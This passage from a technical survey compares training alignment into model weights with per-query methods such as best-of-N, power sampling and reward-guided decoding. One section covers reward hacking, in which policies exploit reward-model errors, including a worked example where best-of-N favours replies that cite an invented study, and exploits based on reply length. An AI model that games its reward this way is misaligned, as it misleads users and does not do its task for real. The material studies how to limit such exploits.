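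The second task was to summarize Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and N = 100. A separate, larger reward model graded the summaries. Best-of-N scored highest at every sampling temperature, and variational best-of-N came closest among the trained methods. It clearly beat PPO at low temperatures and roughly matched it at high ones. In the one example with published scores, the reference model's summary scored 3.08, PPO's 4.59, variational best-of-N's 6.79 and best-of-N's 9.18. Variational best-of-N thus achieved about 61% of best-of-N's improvement over the reference model, though one example is weak evidence about the average.

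These comparisons come closest to directly measuring an amortization gap in alignment. The student and the sampler start from the same reference model and use the same reward model, so the difference comes mainly from moving the search into the weights. The target is also nearly the same as in ordinary RLHF. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) compared best-of-N with the KL-regularized optimum at the same divergence from the reference model, using random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes. The two were within 0.01 nats of each other for every N up to 1,000.

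The measured gap still combines the effects of limited capacity, poor generalization, incomplete training and errors in the estimated quantiles. Neither group trained a copy of the model on a single prompt, which would help to separate these effects. One clue about generalization is that Amini and colleagues' students, trained only on posts from two relationship forums, mostly did about as well on posts from other forums. The summarization test also compares rewards without subtracting a KL penalty, so a student that stayed closer to the reference model would look worse than under the training objective.

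### Repeating the search

One round of distillation trains the student only to match best-of-N from the reference model, but the next round can start from the student. Best-of-2 from a best-of-2 model is the same as best-of-4 from the original, and a third round gives best-of-8. In the mushroom example, where the reference model gives the dangerous reply 60% of the time, a perfect student would give it 36% of the time after one round, 13% after two and 1.7% after three.

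At each step, J-BOND, the practical version of BOND, draws one reply from the student and two from an anchor, a slowly updated average of the student's past weights. The student imitates the better of the anchor's two replies. It also receives a reward of −log 16 if its reply scores below both, and 0 otherwise. A reply of median quality scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(log 16)/4 = log 0.5, the log of its quantile. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND achieved higher reward at a given divergence from the reference model than ordinary reinforcement learning did at any of four penalty strengths. Google used it to train the Gemma 1.1 models. Because the anchor keeps moving, there is no fixed N to measure a shortfall against.

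Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) prove in *Faster WIND* that such repetition converges to the equilibrium of a game between two policies. Each policy's payoff is the logarithm of the probability that its reply scores at least as high as the other's. At equilibrium, changing either policy alone cannot increase its payoff. Without any pull towards the reference model, no other policy beats the final policy more than half the time. If every round mixes some of the reference model back in, the final policy stays closer to that model.

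Yang and colleagues' own method, WIND, removes the logarithm, so the program needs only two replies per prompt. This barely changes the solution when the KL penalty is small. Over three rounds on Llama 3 8B, WIND's score on MT-Bench conversations rose from 7.99 to 8.20, while their version of J-BOND fell from 7.86 to 7.78. On school-level mathematics, WIND finished at 77.2% and J-BOND at 76.1%. They didn't test sampled best-of-N, so these results don't show how much performance either student lost relative to it.

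### Context distillation

A prompt can be the teacher too. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wrote a prompt of about 4,600 words containing fourteen imaginary conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt worked, but it took up much of the text that the model could read at once. They therefore trained the model without the prompt to predict the same next tokens as the original model with it, by minimizing

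KL(π0(y|c,x)‖πθ(y|x))

where c is the prompt. They called this context distillation, and the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on their tests of the three qualities.

This is a forward KL, but it avoids some of the problems of rejection sampling. The teacher can write a reply to any question in one pass, so every training prompt has an example. The student also learns from the teacher's probabilities for every next token, not just the one it sampled. Because both models' probabilities are easy to compute, developers can estimate the remaining divergence without knowing Z(x). However, the student learns only the behavior the prompt produces, including its mistakes.

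*Prompt Baking* (Bhargava et al., 2024) used that divergence both as the training objective and to measure the remaining difference between the trained and prompted models. It also compared the two models on benchmarks. Training worked examples of step-by-step reasoning into the weights improved the model's accuracy when it later answered without them in the prompt. Training a persona into the weights reduced the model's tendency to drift from it over a long conversation. Stopping training early produced a model that followed the prompt only partly, so developers can adjust how strongly the prompt affects the model.

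Giving the trained model the same prompt again often improved its results further. This could happen even if the training was complete, because a student that perfectly imitates the prompted model has new weights, and those weights may respond to the prompt differently.

Some recent methods train a model to match the predictions it makes when given extra information, and have been tested with different divergences. In *Search-E1* (2026), the teacher is given a plan for answering a question with a search tool. The student's average score was 0.440 with the forward KL, 0.428 with the reverse KL, and 0.436 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative. The reverse KL also cut the entropy of the student's output, a measure of its variety, to 41% of its starting value within a hundred steps. *SD-Search* (2026) obtained its best results with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and reports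 that the forward KL spread the student's predictions too widely while the reverse KL narrowed them too much. The differences in score were small, but both papers found that the reverse KL narrowed the student's predictions, as we would expect from the painkiller example.

### When search can be trained in

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyze theoretically how many samples it takes to train search into the weights. They study sharpening, in which a model learns to give replies it already rates highly. In the main case, the reward is the model's own log-probability, so the aim is for the model to give its most likely reply, y*.

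A prompt counts as solved once the student gives y* more than half the time. After that, no search is needed, because always choosing the most likely next token will produce y*. If the whole reply has a probability above one half, each of its tokens must too, given the tokens before it.

The number of samples depends on how well the reference model covers these replies, which they measure with

C = average over prompts of 1/π0(y*|x)

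In the worst case, any method that only draws replies and scores them needs a total number of draws proportional to C/ε², where ε is the share of prompts left unsolved. Fine-tuning on best-of-N samples, with N of about C/ε, matches this limit apart from smaller factors. If y* has a probability of 1 in 10 on half the prompts and 1 in 1,000 on the rest, C is 505. Leaving a tenth of the prompts unsolved would then take roughly 5,000 draws per training prompt, almost entirely because of the harder half. Adjusting the number of draws to each prompt reduces the total from the order of 1/ε² to 1/ε.

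These guarantees assume that some setting of the student's weights reproduces the best-of-N distribution on all prompts. This assumption rules out the capacity part of the amortization gap, and Huang and colleagues give an example where it may fail. They also mention earlier proofs that a network can't compress long step-by-step reasoning into a single pass. Those proofs don't carry over directly to best-of-N, because its draws don't build on one another.

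Reinforcement learning can sometimes avoid the dependence on C if it deliberately explores unfamiliar replies and the model has a simple structure. For one class of linear models, the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with the number of features, while imitating best-of-N can require exponentially many. The proof assumes that y* is more likely than every other reply by at least some fixed factor.

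Huang and colleagues trained small sets of added weights on the most likely of 50 replies. This raised Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy by 19% on the MATH benchmark, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on school mathematics, and Mistral 7B's by 9% on MATH, compared with always choosing the original model's most likely next token. These gains are relative and probably larger than usual, because the researchers chose combinations of model and task on which best-of-50 had already worked well and reported the best checkpoint from each training run.

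A trained student may also solve far fewer problems in one attempt than its starting model could solve in many. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) trained small models on a stronger teacher's assessment of their own replies. Averaged over three benchmarks, a trained student's single attempt solved between 50% and 87% as many problems as its starting model solved at least once across all its attempts. The student fell short in all 27 comparisons. However, the teacher was another model rather than best-of-N, and a sampler could reach the starting model's figure only with a checker that always picked out the correct attempt.

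### The base-model barrier

Reinforcement learning doesn't need ready-made good replies, since the student writes its own. But if the reward only marks whole replies right or wrong, the student has to write a correct reply before it can learn from one. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) analyse this effect in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, using a simplified language model in which only the final layer is trained, on questions with a single correct reply. If the starting model gives that reply with probability α, the number of reward checks needed to reduce the error to ε is roughly proportional to 1/α + 1/ε.

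For a reply of L tokens with k choices for each, a model no better than chance has α = 1/k^L, so the number of checks needed grows exponentially with length. If 5% of prompts start at chance level, getting the average error well below 5% can take exponentially many checks, and in the worst case no algorithm that learns only from right-or-wrong marks does better. More pretraining on correct answers would help, but any amount sufficient to lift those prompts above chance would by itself reduce the error to about the same level.

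In a synthetic test with replies of L = 128 tokens and k = 32 choices for each token, 4 of 32 groups of prompts started with a probability of success below one in a trillion. Reinforcement learning on whole replies never improved these groups, but rewarding each correct token did. With per-token rewards, the number of checks grows with L·k instead of k^L, much as searching step by step needs fewer draws than best-of-N. The theory assumes that the per-token rewards are accurate. It also assumes that only one reply is correct, which makes it pessimistic for alignment, where many replies can be acceptable and α is therefore larger.

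In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the barrier on real models by using reinforcement learning to reward them for producing a particular film quotation. The researchers first fine-tuned some copies of the models on examples of the quotation. The table shows how often each model produced it.

| Model | Original, before RL | Original, after RL | With examples, before RL | With examples, after RL |
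|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

The largest model never produced the quotation in 10,000 attempts, and reinforcement learning did not change that. Supervised examples solved the problem in every case. Developers who want a model to decline a kind of request it has almost never declined could probably do the same, by first writing some refusals for it to imitate.

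Partial credit also helped. When the reward measured how close a reply was to the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B reached almost 50%. On a competition mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-7B went from 4% to 10% when only the final answer counted, and to 92% when correct intermediate steps earned credit. Clay and colleagues conclude that training with detailed rewards can teach behaviours that have negligible probability in the starting model. But the models in these successful runs started with success rates of about 0.5% and 4%. When they first trained the mathematics model to avoid the correct answer, so that it failed all 128 attempts, training with the detailed reward taught it some of the steps, but it never reached the answer.

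## What happens when the reward model is wrong

Moving closer to the target distribution improves replies only while the reward model ranks them correctly. Under strong enough optimization, replies that score well for bad reasons become more common, and the true reward falls. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking, and it affects both amortized and per-query alignment.

### Gold and proxy rewards

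Tracking the true reward with human judges would take an enormous number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its "gold" scores as the true reward. They had this gold model label 100,000 pairs of replies and used most of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies, using reinforcement learning and best-of-N, and tracked the gold score.

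Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and set the reference model's gold score to zero. These curves fitted the results:

best-of-N: gold score = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d·(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Best-of-N loses its whole gain at twice the distance of its peak, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning loses its whole gain at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

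KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing best-of-N with reinforcement learning. Best-of-N looks far more efficient at equal divergence, because reinforcement learning needs much more of it to reach its peak gold score and to pass that peak. But a policy can drift from the reference model in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score, and this drift accumulates because each training step starts where the last one ended. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first had a lower gold score than best-of-N at the same proxy score, but its gold score later peaked higher.

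In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a KL penalty raised the proxy score that a policy reached at a given divergence, but not the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training early. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

The fall in true reward requires errors that are worse among the highest-scoring replies. Random noise in the reward model can't explain it. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then the true reward rises on average by half as much as the proxy score and never drops.

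### How much optimization the data supports

A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimization. Gao and colleagues found that fewer than about 2,000 comparisons left their reward models barely better than chance and that more data helped after that, but they didn't find a clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

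√min(log M, K)

In this argument, the rewards of possible replies are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and only a fraction p of those suit any given prompt. Since the best of n draws from a bell curve lies at most σ·√(2·log n) above the average, the data can't support a gain of more than σ·√(2·log(1+2pM)). Separately, a policy within K nats of the reference model can't gain more than σ·√(2K). Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the data contain no more information to guide further optimization.

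Doubling the data adds 0.69 to log M, which justifies 0.69 more nats of divergence, or about twice as many draws in best-of-N. The reward improves very slowly with more data. If p is close to 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises its ceiling by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, √M explained 80.3%, and M explained 57.1%. But log M explained 99.0%, so those results show that growth is slow but don't identify the exact formula. With noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M on the two larger proxies. The tests used best-of-N and reweighted samples that imitate the KL-regularized target, rather than a trained policy, so the formula remains unconfirmed for amortized alignment.

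### Rare errors and the limits of best-of-N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculate how much loss is unavoidable for a given error in the reward model. They measure the error by ε², the mean squared difference between proxy and true reward over the reference model's replies. A large error on rare replies barely raises this average. Suppose a policy puts all its probability on a set of replies that the reference model produces one time in C, and the reward model is wrong by Δ on that set and right everywhere else. Then ε² is only Δ²/C, but the reward model is wrong by Δ = √(C·ε²) on every reply the policy gives.

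They prove that no per-query method can escape this problem, however many replies it draws. For any method, there are cases in which it falls short of a good policy by at least

¼·√(C·ε²)

in true reward, where C is the coverage measure from the discussion of soft best-of-N, applied here to the good policy. With C = 100 and a root-mean-square error of 0.05, that is a loss of 0.125.

Best-of-N can do worse than this limit. Leaving out constant factors, its loss is at most

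R·C·log(R/ε)/N + √(N·ε²)

where R is the highest possible reward. The first term is the risk of drawing no good reply, and it shrinks as N grows. The second grows, because best-of-N can make a reply up to N times as likely as it was, including one that the reward model badly overrates. The best compromise for N gives a loss of about (C·ε²)^(1/3). If C is close to 1 and ε is 0.01, that is about 0.05, compared with 0.01 for the best possible method. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which no choice of N avoids the slower rate. The useful range of N can also be short. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, cite an experiment in which 25% label noise made best-of-N deteriorate beyond 16 draws.

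The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose penalizes the chi-squared divergence from the reference model instead of the KL divergence. Its target is

π(y|x) = π0(y|x)·max{0, (r(x,y) − c)/β}

where β sets the strength of the penalty and c is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The weight of a reply grows in proportion to its score, whereas under the KL penalty it grows exponentially. The program estimates c from N draws and then uses rejection sampling. They call the method pessimistic because it places limited trust in high scores on rare replies. For a fixed β, its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows, and with the right β the loss matches the lower limit apart from a constant factor. Choosing that β requires knowing both C and ε, so in practice developers have to tune it.

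Suppose a user asks whether a supplement works. One in ten of the reference model's replies is good and scores 1 on both the true reward and the proxy. One in a thousand cites an invented study and scores 0 on the true reward but 2 on the proxy. All other replies score 0 on both.

| Method | Good reply | Invented study | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10.0% | 0.1% | 89.9% |
| Best-of-16 | 80.2% | 1.6% | 18.2% |
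| Best-of-44 (the best N) | 94.8% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 35.9% | 64.1% | 0% |
| KL target at its best λ, 0.29 | 62.5% | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| Pessimistic target at β = 0.1 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The KL target does badly here because the mistake is so large. If the proxy gave the invented study 1.1 instead of 2, the KL target could reach about 97%, while the best-of-N rows would stay the same because best-of-N uses only the ranking. Ichihara and colleagues explain that maximizing the KL-penalized reward is equivalent to maximizing the worst case over a limited set of possible errors. For a reply with probability q under the reference model, that set contains overestimates of at most λ·log(1/q). At λ = 0.1 and q = 0.001 the limit is 0.69, so the set excludes a score that is 2 too high.

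In experiments, the pessimistic sampler helped mainly when the reward model was weak. With Phi-3-Mini, a small reward model and 8,192 draws, best-of-N lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6% relative to the unmodified model, while the pessimistic sampler raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic sampler by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks weren't statistically significant, even though Huang and colleagues tuned β but left N at its maximum. They point out that answers to these tasks are scored only as right or wrong, a case in which their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal.

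### Average reward and win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor if N is well chosen and the aim is to win comparisons. The two results are compatible because they use different definitions of optimality.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
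| Aim | High average true reward | High win rate against the reference model's replies |
| Error of the reward model | Mean squared difference from the true reward | How often the two disagree about which of two typical replies is better |
| Distance of the good policy from the reference model | C, the average of its probability ratio | The part of its probability that exceeds M times the reference model's |

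In the supplement example, raising the proxy score of the invented study from 2 to 2,000 would raise the mean squared error from 0.004 to 4,000. The pairwise disagreement would stay at about 0.001, and best-of-N would behave the same way. Sriraman and Block argue that the pairwise measure suits reward models better than mean squared error does, since developers train them on comparisons and there may be no true numerical reward behind those comparisons.

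Whether to aim for a high win rate or a high average reward depends on what the values are for. In a win rate, a dangerous reply and a slightly clumsy one each count as one lost comparison. That seems reasonable for tone or clarity. For safety, the average reward is the better measure, provided the reward reflects how much harm a reply could do. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss in average reward.

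Even by win rate, best-of-N gets worse when N is too large, since disagreements between proxy and true reward can become up to N times as common. Sriraman and Block propose drawing N replies and returning a random one from the top N/M instead. M sets the strength of selection, so N can grow without harm. With M = 10 and many draws, this method gives the good reply 99% of the time in the supplement example. By win rate, this method can also beat the pessimistic target by an arbitrarily large factor, though they expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice.

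### Setting the strength of selection

Each of these methods has a setting that developers must choose, and the right value depends on errors they can't see. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents HedgeTune, an algorithm that chooses the setting through a one-time calibration. It takes a sample of replies with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to ranks, and solves for the setting at which the expected true reward stops rising. The true scores might come from a stronger model that costs too much to run on every query. In one test, where the researchers made the proxy misleading for only the top 5% of replies, a tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 draws onwards.

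Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, which would make the peak easy to find. This holds if the true reward rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases, but it can't hold for every true reward. Suppose replies are good only if their proxy score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 1%. Best-of-N then returns a good reply 41% of the time at N = 1, 63% at N = 4, 33% at N = 16 and 92% at N = 256.

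A single calibrated setting still has to serve every prompt, so it brings back a small amount of amortization. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, set the strength separately for each prompt by looking at its highest proxy scores. After scaling scores to lie between 0 and 1, the program takes the top K of N draws and computes

κ = average over the top K of log[(1 − r_next)/(1 − r_i)]

where r_next is the highest score outside the top K. A large κ means that many replies crowd near the maximum. Hsu and colleagues call this a heavy tail and argue for caution there, because choosing the very highest score adds little real quality and mostly exploits errors. When high scores are rare, they argue for stronger selection in order to find them.

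The program turns κ into a number α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ0), where κ0 is a constant, and gives each reply the weight [1 + (α−1)·r/λ]^(1/(α−1)). As α approaches 1, this becomes soft best-of-N, and at α = 2 the weight grows linearly with the score. If the top three scores for a prompt are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96, and the next is 0.92, then κ is 1.39, and with κ0 = 0.1, α is 1.93. For another prompt with scores of 0.62, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.58, κ is 0.07 and α is 1.43. At λ = 0.1, a reply that scores 1 gets 1.9 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 when α is 1.93, 3.4 times when α is 1.43, and 148 times under soft best-of-N.

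Hsu and colleagues report that, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, true reward peaked higher than with the pessimistic sampler and did not later decline as it did with best-of-N. They acknowledge that the estimate of κ is noisy below about 50 draws. A more basic weakness is that the rule uses only proxy scores, so it can't distinguish a rare excellent reply from a rare exploit and selects strongly in both cases.

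### Learning the reward from examples

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask when examples are enough to learn to choose good replies, without assuming a reward model with a known error. In their setting, every reply is either good or bad, and the reference model gives a good one with at least some fixed probability γ. The training data show which of several sampled replies to each prompt are good. The learner also knows a class of possible reward functions that includes the true one.

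Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible exactly when that class of reward functions has a finite "alignment dimension", as they call it. This is the size of the largest set of reply pairs, each with its prompt, that meets the following condition: whichever reply is picked from each pair, some reward function in the class makes all the picked replies good and all the others bad. When the dimension is infinite, seeing the better reply in any number of pairs may reveal nothing about which reply is better in the next pair.

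This requirement is weaker than being able to predict every reward. Suppose each prompt has two possible replies, a refusal that is always good and an answer that is good for some prompts and bad for others, without any pattern. Nobody could learn which answers are good, but the alignment dimension is zero because it is enough to return the refusal whenever it appears among the samples and the answer otherwise. Fitting a good-or-bad reward model first can still fail, because a model that marks every unseen answer as good fits the data perfectly but gives no reason to prefer the refusal.

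A pessimistic rule, which accepts a reply only if it is good under every reward function consistent with the data, solves this example, but in others it rejects every reply. Hanneke and colleagues' method instead learns to compare pairs of replies, runs a tournament among the candidates, and returns the one with the most wins. If there are B bad candidates and the comparisons between good and bad ones are correct, each good candidate beats all B bad ones, while a bad candidate can win at most B − 1 times. With γ = 0.1 and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the method needs 37 candidates and 666 comparisons for each prompt. The theory assumes error-free labels and does not establish whether a reward model with graded scores would avoid the failures of one that only labels replies good or bad.

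### Undoing an exploit

Suppose a developer using best-of-1,024 discovers the invented studies after release. Lowering N to 44 cuts their share from 64% to 4% from the next query onward, and the developer can do this for questions about supplements alone. If training has put the preference into the weights, the developer has no equivalent setting to change. They can train the model again or return to an earlier checkpoint, but either may also change replies to unrelated prompts.

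The worst case also differs. Best-of-N makes no reply more than N times as likely, so with 64 draws, an exploit that the reference model produces once in a million replies can appear at most 64 times in a million. Training has no such fixed limit. When Clay and colleagues deliberately rewarded a film quotation, it spread to nearly every reply, and an accidental exploit could presumably spread as far. Both methods are vulnerable to a mistake that the reward model makes on every prompt. If it prefers long replies, for example, best-of-N will select for length each time.

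### When falling short of the target helps

A trained policy that hasn't reached its target may have exploited the reward model less, in which case part of the amortization gap would protect users. The evidence supports this for the part of the gap that comes from incomplete training. The gold scores of Gao and colleagues' policies peaked and then fell with further training, even though the proxy scores kept rising. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern for DPO and two related methods, which have no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. When the KL constraint was loose, the models did best after about a quarter of the first pass through the data and then got worse.

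In two studies, smaller policies did not overoptimize less, which suggests that limited capacity does not protect users. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found almost the same difference between proxy and gold scores. Both policies' gold scores also peaked at nearly the same divergence. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, did worst. It moved further from the reference model under the same settings and deteriorated almost immediately, while the model with 6.9 billion parameters was less prone to overoptimization.

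Reply length is a likely explanation. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well length alone predicted which replies training had made more probable. It predicted them much better for the smallest model than for the larger ones. A preference for longer replies takes little capacity to learn and applies to every prompt, so a small model can pick it up without learning subtler differences in quality. The preference is also a systematic error, so sharing weights across prompts doesn't average it out. Penalizing length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but didn't stop the overoptimization.

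Neither study isolated the part of the gap that comes from poor generalization to new prompts, so its effect on exploitation is unknown. Incomplete training does protect against exploitation, but a developer can get similar protection without a gap by choosing a larger λ or a smaller N.

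## Head-to-head tests of trained and per-query alignment

Few experiments directly compare a trained policy with a per-query method. Those that do mostly use mathematics, because a program can check the answers. Most of them also give the two methods different information about which replies are good.

### Power sampling and reinforcement learning

Power sampling uses only a model's own probabilities to make its already likely replies more likely. Karan and Du compared it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that draws several replies to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The GRPO models had been trained on competition mathematics from the MATH dataset. Power sampling used no reward and no training problems, so the two methods did not use the same information to favor some replies over others.

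The tests were 500 math problems (MATH), 164 programming tasks (HumanEval), 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 805 general requests (AlpacaEval 2.0). The first three columns show the percentage solved with a single answer. The last shows the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-turbo, which was also the judge.

| Model | Method | Mathematics | Programming | Science | General requests |
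|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Unchanged | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.6 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.1 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unchanged | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.1 |
| | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.6 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.6 |
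| Phi-3.5-mini | Unchanged | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.8 |
| | Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.2 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.7 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.7 |

On mathematics, the sampler came within four points of GRPO on both Qwen models, and it did better than GRPO on programming and general requests. However, lowering the temperature alone, without any search, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 69.0%, about three quarters of the sampler's gain. On programming, the sampler led GRPO by 6 tasks out of 164 on one Qwen model and 10 on the other. It led by 60 points on Phi, but GRPO training had gone badly there and left the model worse at programming than before. The science scores also depend on how a program reads the answer. Azizi and colleagues accept only an exact letter, and attribute differences from earlier published figures to this rule.

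This method generates nearly nine tokens for each one it keeps. Karan and Du estimate that answering a test set this way takes about as much generation as one pass of GRPO through a training set of the same size, with eight replies per problem. Real training runs use more problems and more replies, but a developer only has to do the training once.

Karan and Du also counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. On MATH, GRPO's advantage disappeared after the first attempt because its replies were too similar. The sampler stayed ahead of GRPO and eventually matched the unchanged model, so it had not lost variety. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reproduced Karan and Du's main conclusions with a faster sampler, which in one comparison took 0.36 minutes per prompt instead of 4.1.

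A later test was much less favourable. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran the original sampler on newer models and trained their own GRPO versions on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They added AIME, a harder competition, and limited every reply to 8,192 tokens. These are percentages solved in one attempt:

| Test | Model | Most likely token | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | GRPO |
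|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Ordinary sampling in this study already used a fairly low temperature of 0.6, so the fair comparison is with the low-temperature rows of the earlier table. Relative to those rows, power sampling gained 3 to 8 points on mathematics in the first study, compared with 2 to 4 in this one. GRPO gained about 10 points on the Qwen models in the first study and 13 on all three in this one. The near tie in the first study therefore seems to result partly from weaker training and partly from the sampler's larger gains.

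On AIME, the sampler also raised the share of replies with no final answer from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition from 7% to 13%. On MATH, even with eight attempts per problem, power sampling with Qwen3-4B solved 80.0% of problems at least once, slightly fewer than ordinary sampling with eight attempts (81.6%) and fewer than the GRPO model solved in one attempt.

Some of GRPO's advantage comes from habits that are easy to copy without training. When Zhang and colleagues made the unchanged Qwen3-4B begin every reply with "Alright", the GRPO model's usual first word, Qwen3-4B's score across four years of AIME rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from training. Amortized alignment avoids searching over replies for each question, but it can teach a model to write longer ones. The GRPO model's replies averaged 6,504 tokens, against 3,248 for the unchanged model.

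*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) removed the difference in reward by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same self-reward that power sampling uses. GRPO improved accuracy on MATH less than power sampling did. Fine-tuning the model on the sampler's outputs also worked better than GRPO, even though it too stores the result in the weights. GRPO's smaller gain was therefore probably due to reinforcement learning rather than to amortization itself. This agrees with what Talwar and colleagues found when they trained a small set of added weights towards the power distribution.

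### Reward-guided decoding and DPO

Tests of preference alignment, where no program can check a reply, usually compare DPO with a decoder that adjusts each next token according to a learned reward. In *LLMdoctor*, Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested several such decoders on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. The decoders all steered a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and the DPO model started from the same checkpoint. GPT-4o compared the replies to 300 test prompts. The score counts a tie as half a win, so 50% means equal quality.

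| Decoder | How it steers | Score against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | Scores each partial reply with an ordinary reward model | 26.2% |
| Transfer-Q | Estimates the value of each token with the help of an aligned model | 33.4% |
| CARDS | Redraws short segments until their reward is high enough | 41.6% |
| GenARM | Uses a reward model trained to score single tokens | 52.3% |
| LLMdoctor | Uses a guide model trained on token-level rewards | 61.0% |

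Three of the four existing decoders lost to DPO. The reward models and DPO learned from the same human choices, so this comparison is fairer than the ones on mathematics, though the scorers differed between methods. LLMdoctor also had information that DPO lacked, because it finds which tokens matter by comparing the model's probabilities when prompted for helpful replies with those when prompted for unhelpful ones.

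With 300 prompts, the 95% margin of error on these scores is roughly five points either way. GenARM's result is therefore a statistical tie with DPO, while LLMdoctor's lead is probably real for this judge and these prompts. LLMdoctor's inventors chose and tuned the competing methods, taking settings from the original papers or tuning them on a validation set. This is normal practice, but inventors have more reason to keep improving their own method than a rival's. LLMdoctor's lead also depended on its "flow-guided" rewards, without which it scored 52.8%.

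During decoding, the large model and the guide each make one pass per token, so the method doesn't need to generate many complete replies. The practical case for it is strongest with larger models. A 70-billion-parameter model steered by a 7-billion-parameter guide won 82.5% of comparisons against a fixed 7-billion-parameter model, and a 70-billion-parameter model trained with DPO won 82.0%. The half-point difference isn't meaningful, but with the guide, the developer had to train only the small model.

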